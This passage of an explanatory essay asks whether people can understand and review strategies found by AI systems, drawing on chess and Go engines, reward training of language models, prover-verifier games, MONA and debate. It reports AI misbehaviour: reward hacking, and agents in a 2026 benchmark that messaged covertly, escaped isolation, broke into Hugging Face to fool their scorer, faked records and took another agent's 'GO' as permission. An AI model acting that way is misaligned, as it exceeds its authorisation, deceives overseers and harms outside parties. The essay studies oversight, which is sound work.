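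The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Something is still missing without search. In a tournament between programs, each network that played without search was rated more than 400 points below its counterpart with search:

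| | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and the Stockfish version that taught it | 2299 | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, using its value network | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, using its value network | 2418 | 2858 |

By the usual rating formula, gaps of this size mean the version without search would score 6 to 9 percent against the one with search. Larger networks did better, but going from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues think it is unclear whether even larger networks would close the gap.

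Without search, the network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all looked completely winning, it sometimes switched between plans and made no progress. A closed set of won positions without a countdown has the same problem. Letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves fixed it.

### Compact for a network, but not for a person

So a strong network must contain patterns, but a person may not be able to use them. At four bytes each, 270 million parameters take up about 1.1 gigabytes, some 7,000 times as much as the short Connect Four solution that somebody tried to memorise with flash cards. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network of similar size that does 12.8 billion arithmetic operations to choose one move, which would take a person about 400 years at one operation per second. The network is far smaller than the tablebase,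 but it still stores and calculates far too much to fit within Michie's human window.

Some of what such a network has learned matches human ideas. Monroe and Chalmers consider their network's understanding of chess closer to a person's than that of conventional programs. One example is the *fortress*, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break down, which chess players had named long before computers had trouble with it. In one such position, the network assigned a probability of 92.8 percent to the only move that draws and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still gave an evaluation that normally means an almost certain win for the stronger side.

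Monroe and Chalmers chose a few striking positions, though, so we can't tell from their examples how much of the network's skill people would recognise. Lomasov and colleagues also found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another chess network.

People can also have a compact idea that the network lacks. Late in a game of Go, the board sometimes splits into regions that no longer affect one another. A mathematical theory then gives the exact value of each region and shows how to combine those values. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, used this theory to test KataGo on 120 positions that White can win by half a point. A program based on the theory won all 120 as White, while KataGo, with 100 looks per move, won 109.

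In one of these endgames only one move wins, and KataGo failed to find it even with 200,000 looks. It estimated the chance of winning at 30 to 34 percent, when the true figure was 100. The theory fits in a book, but KataGo had not learned it from millions of games, just as it had not learned the simple point about rings of stones.

### Tablebases or AlphaZero as the model

People have made opposite predictions about whether humans will be able to understand future machine strategies. In an online discussion of whether anyone could explain move 37, one participant expected that people would be able to understand most strategies that AI systems discover, given a proper explanation. If so, requiring strategies to be explainable might reduce performance only slightly. Another participant thought that AlphaZero was the wrong example to reason from and that the 262-move chess win was a better one.

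The second view draws on *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, in which Thomas Griffiths argues that people break problems into subgoals because they have little time and computing power. A machine with enough of both can plan straight to the final goal, so its plan needn't have any parts a person would recognise. Griffiths gives the example of Rubik's cube. Computer searches have shown that at most 20 moves will solve it from any position, but the shortest solutions have little structure and come from a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They work in stages, such as completing one side, and memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences.

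People can't follow the shortest solutions to a Rubik's Cube, but they have a method that always works and takes about 30 more moves. This is Niblett's distinction between optimal and correct play. The 262-move chess win leaves much less room for such a method, because White often has only one move that keeps the win. Whether people can find a usable substitute for the machine's strategy therefore depends on how many good choices the problem allows, as well as on how the machine solved it.

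A tablebase is also unusual because nothing about how it is built favours short descriptions. Leela's strong network got 99.77 percent of the test positions right without searching, which it could hardly do without patterns that cover many cases. For systems trained this way, AlphaZero is a better guide than a tablebase to what to expect from most decisions.

The remaining decisions can still matter a great deal. If every move had an independent 0.23 percent chance of being a mistake, about 9 percent of games with 40 such moves would contain at least one. This is only a rough estimate, because real mistakes cluster in difficult positions. Someone who learned all of the network's patterns would also learn its blind spots, and would need the search to correct them. The comparison with tablebases fits well in those positions.

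The evidence for the optimistic view is also thin. One example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and gave supporting characters more resources early on than people usually did. That choice is easy to understand, but it is only one part of the program's strategy. A strategy can also be learnable without being explainable, and move 37 may be an example.

### Whether outcome rewards create new strategies

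Developers train language models in a similar loop, usually without the search. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Unlike AlphaZero, which starts from random play, a language model starts with what it learned from an enormous amount of human text. If the rewards only bring out methods that the model learned from that text, people can probably follow them.

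In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem, before and after such training. A model with a chance *p* of solving a problem in one try has a chance 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it at least once in *k* tries.

Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance on each of two problems. Training raises its chance on the first to 60 percent and lowers its chance on the second to zero. On average, the model then solves this share of the two problems:

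| | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

The model has become much more reliable, but the range of problems it can solve at all has shrunk. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems before training than after, when it had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the working for 25 hard problems that the untrained model had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's answers let it solve new problems.

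A solution can be new in practice even if the untrained model could have produced it. If a plan needed three independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same as the chance of a person playing move 37, a model would produce it once in a trillion tries, so nobody would ever see it. A training process that made the plan common would in effect have discovered it. The solutions that Yue and colleagues studied were much less rare. The untrained models found them within about a thousand tries.

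ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reward-based training for much longer, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the longer training clearly extended what the model could do on tasks it was bad at to begin with, especially two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that training in stages taught a model to solve an entire family of artificial problems designed to need new strategies.

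It is hard to know whether a real language model already had a method, because nobody can inspect everything the model learned from. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using a small artificial language. They taught a model single replacement steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then gave it long strings to reduce to one target letter and rewarded it only for ending on the right letter. The harder strings needed more single steps than the model had space to write in its answer.

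Before the reward training, the model failed on all 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. Afterwards it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 tries. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", where the single steps would first produce "bc". Training first made the single steps more reliable, and the combined ones overtook them later.

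A model could also earn the reward by writing an invalid step that happened to end on the right letter. The training method discouraged this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. It strengthens a habit in proportion to

share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. A valid shortcut that appears in three successes and one failure scores 3/4 − 1/12, or about 0.67, so it becomes more common. An invalid step that appears in two successes and nine failures scores 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25, so it becomes rarer. A simpler method that only imitates successful attempts copies both, and in the experiment it produced many more invalid steps.

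Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, which learned to simplify logic circuits. They also found that the new strategies depended on how the first stage of training had organised the individual steps. This makes the two sides easier to reconcile, because training with rewards can produce methods that the model practically never used before, while building them from parts it already has.

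The combined steps were new to the model, but anyone who knows the single steps can take them apart and check them. In this experiment, at least, outcome rewards produced strategies that people can follow. The artificial language has exact rules, but when a model combines steps in ordinary prose, a reader may have to guess what it skipped. The models in these experiments are also small compared with leading systems, and there seems to be no comparable test of the models behind the mathematical results of 2026.

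### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify

A developer can also change the reward to favour answers that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

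The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to look for another. Over several rounds the verifier becomes harder to fool.

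By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as those of the original model, but the trained model had gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent without the verifier. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*, and 20 percentage points is a substantial loss on school mathematics.

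The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked with verifiers that had used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute but failed with those that had used a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The sneaky prover may have predicted the verifier's mistakes more easily because the two were so similar.

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the cost, because the model had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. They trained one model only to get correct answers and another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. These are the results on 1,024 test problems, for much smaller models:

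| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same model's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original method | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, so a translator could pass with a clean argument unrelated to how the first model reached its answer. That is fine for someone who only needs to check a piece of mathematics, but a reviewer who wants to know why a system chose a plan would still need to test the explanation on changed cases.

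Rewarding a system for checkable answers doesn't guarantee that people will understand them either. A system trained to satisfy a simple checker might produce more proofs that people can verify but not follow, like the one about Pythagorean triples.

### Rewarding steps that a person approves in advance

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which puts human judgement earlier in the process. Ordinary training credits an action for good results that come later, even if nobody can see how the action helped. MONA removes this credit. When the system takes an action, an overseer judges how useful it seems for the future, and the system learns only from that judgement and the action's immediate result.

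In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model can learn to write easy tests because they make its program look successful. Under MONA, the program's success doesn't count toward the reward for writing the tests, so the model has no such reason to make them easy.

This should raise the share of strategies that people can follow, because an action earns approval only if an overseer can see its point. It could also rule out good strategies. An overseer who judged move 37 when AlphaGo played it would probably have rated it poorly, as the commentators did. A system trained this way could still find surprising moves, but it would need to persuade the overseer that they were worth making.

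The loss in performance is harder to state for MONA than for the prover and verifier. The researchers tested MONA in settings where a system could cheat. Ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but some of that reward came from cheating, and MONA did better at the task the researchers intended. These experiments therefore don't show how much performance MONA would lose on a task where a strategy that no overseer would approve was a good one.

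### Signs to look for before studying the strategy

These experiments suggest some signs that a reviewer can look for before anyone has tried to learn the strategy:

| Sign | Kind it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many choices work, so a simpler method may do nearly as well | Undiscovered | Solving Rubik's cube in stages |
| New steps can be taken apart into familiar ones | Undiscovered | Combined steps in the artificial language |
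| An overseer had to see the point of each action during training | Undiscovered | MONA |
| The network chooses well without search, and people can practise against it with quick feedback | Learned by practice | Go openings |
| Only one choice works, and it looks good only after a deep search | Unfollowable | Leela's rarest exceptions |
| Exhaustive calculation produced the answers, with no need to keep them short | Unfollowable | The 262-move win |

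Nobody has tested how well these signs predict what people can learn, and different parts of one strategy may show different signs. If the system uses search, the reviewer can check some of the signs directly by running it on the same cases with no search, a small search and a large search. If a decision stays the same throughout, it probably rests on patterns, and people can try to learn those first. The decisions that change only after a very large search are the most likely to be exceptions that nobody can explain.

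## Reviewing a strategy that people can follow once it is explained

If people can follow a strategy once someone explains it, a reviewer can judge it much as she would judge a colleague's proposal. The danger arises before the review, when people decide what to forbid and what to test without having thought of the strategy.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example from a decade earlier. An agent in a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets, so it learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A list of forbidden actions might have included changing the score or the game's code, but the agent did neither. The loop would also have passed a test of whether the reward rose during training. Anyone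 who watched the boat for a minute could see that it wasn't racing.

A broader rule, such as "earn points only by racing", would prohibit the loop. But somebody still has to look at what the agent is doing and decide whether it breaks the rule.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a particular weakness and instructed it to retrieve a piece of data, called a *flag*, using only that weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

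The motive seemed obvious at first. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's first account was similar, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* (2026).

A month later, investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a different explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that within hours of starting their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool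 the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and got away with cheating, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The investigators could reconstruct this because the agents had left records of their actions and written reasoning. An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and most agents gave more than one.

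| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

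The scorer was the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30 percent. The early explanation was therefore incomplete but had some basis, and OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a main cause of the incident. The timing is the strongest evidence against it as a full explanation, because agents searching only for answers would have had no reason to continue once they could produce any flag.

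This is still only the apparent motive. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the model's sorting in detail, and agents had deliberately faked entries in about 7 percent of the records, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI limited the investigation to particular dates and questions, and could redact the report. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* online also objected that the investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack.

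In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about beforehand, including the number of agents and their goal. But people don't need special expertise to judge the break-in. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and a few agents refused to take part. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described systems that were aware that cheating went against their users' intentions and cheated anyway.

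*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that there had also been warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. Their staff closed the security hole they knew about and rebuilt the shared system, which happened to erase the messages. About a day after the tests restarted, agents were leaving messages again by another route. Closing one route did little good because the agents still had the same reason to communicate.

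OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not run this kind of monitoring on these tests. It has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so its claim is weak evidence that a monitor can catch behaviour nobody has thought of.

### Getting the explanation before the approval

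According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. A reviewer can also ask about motives before a strategy runs. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for this, but an invented case shows how one might work.

A company uses an AI system to reduce the number of customer complaints that stay open for more than ten days. The company's rules forbid the system from deleting complaints or closing unresolved ones. The system proposes sending customers a follow-up question, which pauses the ten-day clock until they reply. No rule forbids this, and it could be a sensible idea or a trick.

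The reviewer asks for an explanation before she approves the plan. The system answers that many complaints lack an order number, and that asking for it early saves time. If she waited until the number of overdue complaints had halved, the good result would make almost any explanation sound convincing. She should also refuse a risky step if the system can't give a specific reason for it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful.

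Next, a colleague reads the explanation, restates it in her own words and predicts what the system will do. She expects it to send questions on the first day, and only to customers who left something out. If she can't make a prediction, the explanation is too vague or the strategy is harder to follow than it seemed. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the stated reason is the real one, so the reviewer still needs to test the explanation on changed cases.

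The colleague who reviews the strategy should be a person, because another AI agent may approve it too easily. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

The reviewer also asks what the strategy does besides reach its goal. The follow-up questions take up customers' time, and they stop the clock even when the company caused the delay. In other plans, she should look for new access, irreversible changes, and effects on the records people would use to notice a problem. She should check credentials especially carefully because they are useful for almost any goal, so she can't tell much from the stated goal about what else a system might do with them.

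Before the plan runs, the two of them write down what would show that the explanation was wrong. Here, that would be questions sent to customers whose complaints were already complete, or questions sent on the ninth day. Somebody then has to check for these. A similar note about Hugging Face might have read, "If the agents only want the answers, they will stop once they have them." Anyone checking the message board would have seen that they didn't stop.

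### What a surprising move says about the reviewer

Some people would argue that a reviewer who finds a plan odd should trust the system more than her own judgement. Yudkowsky (2016) made this argument about Go in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He said that if a person thinks one move is best and a far stronger program plays another, she should conclude that she has misjudged at least one of them. He compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to spotting a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

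Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, qualified this after AlphaGo lost the fourth game, saying that its play seemed to mix moves that only looked stupid with a few that were stupid. He still thought the argument held for chess, where programs had been far better than people for years. The attack on KataGo later showed that even a Go program much stronger than people can have serious weaknesses.

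Even if the system never makes mistakes, its goal may differ from the reviewer's. Yudkowsky's argument relies on instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as *instrumentally efficient* relative to a person if its strategy always does at least as well, "under its own preferences", as the best one she can think of. In Go this is enough to justify trusting the program's moves, because a win counts as success for both the program and the person judging them. The boat may have been very good at collecting rewards, but a reviewer who trusted its skill would have been wrong to conclude that its strange route was a clever way to win the race.

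The stronger a system is, the less likely it is to have made a plain mistake. If it proposes an odd plan, the reviewer may have missed a good idea, or the system may be pursuing something she doesn't want, and the system's strength doesn't help her tell which.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 plans a week, of which 950 aim at what the reviewer wants and 50 aim at something else. If 4 percent of the 950 and 60 percent of the 50 look odd to her, she sees 38 odd plans with the right aim and 30 with the wrong one. So 44 percent of the odd plans have the wrong aim, compared with 5 percent of all the plans. With these made-up rates, surprise is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but rejecting every odd plan would be wasteful, since more than half of them are good ideas she hadn't thought of.

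Once a reviewer can follow the explanation of a strategy, she no longer has to trust the system's skill. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century looking for ways to cool their houses. They wouldn't understand a diagram of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics. But if someone suggested letting water evaporate indoors, they might see the similarity to how sweat cools the body and judge the idea for themselves.

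### How many reviewers this takes

The 1,000 plans also show how much work the procedure involves. Assume that a full review takes one hour in total: half an hour for the reviewer to question the explanation, a quarter for her colleague to restate it and make predictions, and a quarter to write down what would show it to be wrong. If each person has 25 hours a week for this work, the number of people needed is

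plans per week × hours per plan ÷ 25

For 1,000 plans, this comes to 40 people. The company could save work by having someone look at each plan for three minutes and giving only the odd ones a full review. It could also fully review a random tenth of the 932 plans that look ordinary.

| Approach | Hours per week | People needed | Plans with the wrong aim that get a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
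| Full review of every plan | 1,000 | 40 | 50 of 50 |
| Quick look, then full review of odd plans | 118 | 5 | 30 of 50 |
| The same, plus a random tenth of the rest | 211 | 9 | About 32 of 50 |

Reviewing the random tenth nearly doubles the work and catches only about two more bad plans a week. But it lets the company estimate how many it is missing, because two bad plans in a tenth of the rest suggest about 20 in all of it. One week's sample could easily contain none or four, so the company would need to combine the results of many weeks.

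Once people understand a strategy, they don't have to work it out again every time the system uses it. If the 1,000 plans used only 200 different strategies, full reviews would take 200 hours and need eight people, plus some time to sort the plans into groups. Grouping also helps reviewers notice strategies that involve many agents. In May one of OpenAI's agents left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which might look harmless to someone who saw only that agent's record. A reader in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* worries that no individual record will make such coordination obvious.

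Working out an explanation from records afterwards can take far longer than an hour. Three people spent a total of six days on the Hugging Face investigation and used about $400,000 worth of AI computing. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of *tokens* long. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much. At that speed, 1,300 records of a million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work.

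Wijk and colleagues therefore had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's software, and the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators had an AI model review the case again, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A company that uses AI to read its plans should therefore have people read some of the originals, including some that the AI described as harmless.

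The estimate of one hour per plan is realistic only if the system explains its plans in a form people can read quickly. If a full review took eight hours, the company would need 320 people to check all 1,000 plans. With 40 people it could check only 125 a week, so it would have to let the system carry out fewer plans or let most of them run without a full review.

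## Reviewing a strategy that people cannot follow

A reviewer will sometimes get a plan that tests well but that nobody can explain, no matter how long they study it. Chess players can't explain the longest tablebase wins either, but they trust them. They have good reasons to, but most of those reasons don't apply outside board games.

### Why people can trust a table that nobody understands

People can trust the 262-move win because three conditions hold. The rules of chess are complete, so no piece can make a move that the program doesn't allow for. The goal is exact, because nobody disputes what counts as checkmate. The table covers every position, so it accounts for every reply Black could make.

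Machines have gone wrong when they lacked only one of three things: complete rules, the right goal and the ability to examine every position. Go has complete rules and an exact goal, but no program can examine every position, and KataGo misjudged rings of stones. The boat-racing agent had the wrong goal. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was wrong about the rules because it hadn't accounted for some of the ways its agents could reach the internet and each other.

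In the open world, all three conditions usually fail together. Suppose a water company lets an AI system decide when to run its 30 pumps. The system proposes a schedule that should cut the electricity bill by 12 percent, but nobody can explain why the schedule turns the pumps on and off at those times.

| Condition | Chess ending | Pump schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | The laws of chess | A computer model of the pipes, which omits a valve that a worker left half shut |
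| Exact goal | Checkmate | A low electricity bill, though the company also wants safe and reliable water |
| Every case covered | An entry for each position | Tests on past days, although the pumps alone can be on or off in about a billion combinations |

More testing won't turn this schedule into a tablebase. The company has other options, but each gives a narrower assurance than the table does.

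### Proving one property instead of explaining the whole

A reviewer can sometimes prove the property she cares about most without explaining the rest of the strategy. For example, a program of unknown quality might be playing White in the ending of king and rook against king. Black's king starts in the upper half of the board, and the reviewer wants a guarantee that it never reaches the lower half.

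White's rook starts on the fourth row, out of reach of Black's king, and White's own king is on some other row. A checker allows only moves that preserve these conditions. Black's king moves one square at a time, so to get below the fourth row it would have to step onto that row. It can't, because the rook attacks every other square there. If the program proposes a forbidden move, the checker slides the rook along the row instead. The rook always has a safe square, because Black's king can reach at most three of the row's eight squares.

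This short proof holds however badly the program plays. Researchers call a checker that overrules a program in this way a *shield*.

The shield guarantees nothing else, though. With White's king on a6, the rook on b4 and Black's king on a8, the position satisfies the rule, but if Black is to move, the game is drawn by stalemate. White could also move the rook back and forth forever.

The water company could build a shield that keeps the pressure in every street above a minimum. The system might then save electricity by leaving water in a tank for days, while the chlorine that keeps it safe breaks down. The shield would not prevent this, because its rule covers only pressure. The proof that the shield works would also apply to the computer model, which is missing a valve, and not to the real pipes. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world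 is probably infeasible.

### Letting two models argue in front of a weak judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a person decides who won. They proved that, under ideal conditions, the person can correctly judge answers to problems far too large for her to solve.

Suppose one model gives the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, along with the value at the halfway point. Its opponent checks the halfway value. If that value is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half; if it is right, any mistake is in the second. The opponent picks a half, the first model gives the value in the middle of that half, and the process repeats. After 20 halvings a single step remains, which the judge checks by hand. An opponent that has the correct values can always trace a mistake to that step.

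*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only needs to look up which version the company runs.

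A game of chess is a debate of this type. One player claims that a position is won, the other chooses the replies, and a judge who knows only the rules can see whether the game ends in checkmate. She doesn't need to understand any of the 262 moves. But the result is reliable only if the defender finds the best replies. If the defender misses a drawing move, the judge will accept a false claim.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

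The original proof assumed that both models had unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest model can win by hiding a mistake where its opponent can't find it.

Suppose a dishonest model claims that 8,051 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can point to the range containing 83, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. But if the number is instead the product of two secret 300-digit primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. A quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test still shows that the number isn't prime, so both models can tell that at least one range contains a factor, but not which one. The opponent has to guess, the dishonest model divides the chosen range into ten again, and after a few rounds the judge almost certainly checks a range that is empty.

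Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. A reviewer of the pump schedule could face the same problem if a model split "this schedule is safe" into thousands of plausible claims and one of them was false.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, avoids the problem by having the model write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the software example, the model would document how and why every piece of the code works. The judge still reads only a little of the argument, but the model has to write all of it, and the argument for a strategy that nobody can explain might be enormous.

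In the 2025 version, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and marks its estimate as too high or too low.

Suppose the prover and the estimator can both determine that exactly one of ten claims is false, but not which one. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true, and gives the main claim, which needs all ten, no chance. The prover picks a claim and argues that 90 percent is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw.

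Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with the prover using only moderately more computing power. The number of claims in each round must stay small, because the computing power needed includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims, which is about a billion for ten claims.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of changing, where *ρ* measures how delicate the argument is.

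Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Errors in two of the eight would wipe out the majority. If those two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to fall, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 12 steps that must all be right, one error at a random step is enough. Each step has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 12. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.)

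A forced win in chess resembles the chain, because one overlooked reply can save Black. Debate of this type may therefore be least useful for strategies in which only one choice works, which are also the ones people are least likely to follow. The judge must also be able to settle the last claim. In chess she can do this by looking at the board, but in the water company's case the last claim might be that an old valve will close in a hard frost, which she cannot settle by hearing more argument.

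### Choosing a weaker strategy and measuring the loss

The company could reject the system's schedule and use one its engineers understand, such as filling the tanks at night, when electricity is cheap. If the yearly bill is $2 million, and this schedule saves 9 percent while the system's would save 12, the company spends an extra $60,000 a year to have a schedule it can follow.

An average can hide rare failures. The simple schedule might do nearly as well on 360 days and run short of water on the five hottest. The engineers should run both schedules on the same days, including the bad ones, and compare the worst results separately.

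They should also distrust the 12 percent. The system picked the schedule that scored best in the computer model, so part of that score may come from the model's mistakes. The simple schedule was fitted less closely to the model, so its 9 percent is probably more accurate. The real loss from using the simple schedule may therefore be less than three points, or zero.

In chess, a tablebase shows exactly how much a player loses by using a weaker method. Suppose a player's method for queen against rook takes 40 moves from a position that could be won in 31. The player still wins, because the rules allow 50 moves, but would not win with a method that takes 55. For the 262-move win, nobody knows a weaker method that still works, and there may not be one. Developers can also train a model to prefer answers that a weaker checker can verify, but the model may lose some accuracy.

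### Limiting the damage, or declining

If the company still wants to use the unexplained schedule, it can test the schedule in one district, with engineers ready to restore the old one within minutes. After 300 days without a failure, the company could be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below about 1 percent a day, if the days are alike and independent. A 1 percent daily chance would still mean three or four failures a year. The company might accept that rate if a failure means an hour of low pressure, but not if it means contaminated water.

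AI developers also limit consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's arrangements since the Hugging Face break-in. The company trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors them during training. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

Layers help less when one weakness can defeat them all. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one stolen password opens all three, and a model obtains it once in 1,000 attempts, all three fail together at least once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer should therefore look for anything the layers share.

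The last option is to reject the strategy. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it would push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release because of bad test results, not because nobody could explain the model's plans. Rejecting a plan that has passed every test is harder, because the benefit is visible and the danger is only a possibility.

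### Michie's warning, and the comparison with medicines

Michie doubted that such plans should run important systems. In 1988 he and Hayes-Michie set out to store knowledge as rules that both computers and people can interpret, which they called the "principle of symmetry". They wrote that without it, the move toward automating functions such as air-traffic control and nuclear accident warning "is seen as dangerous".

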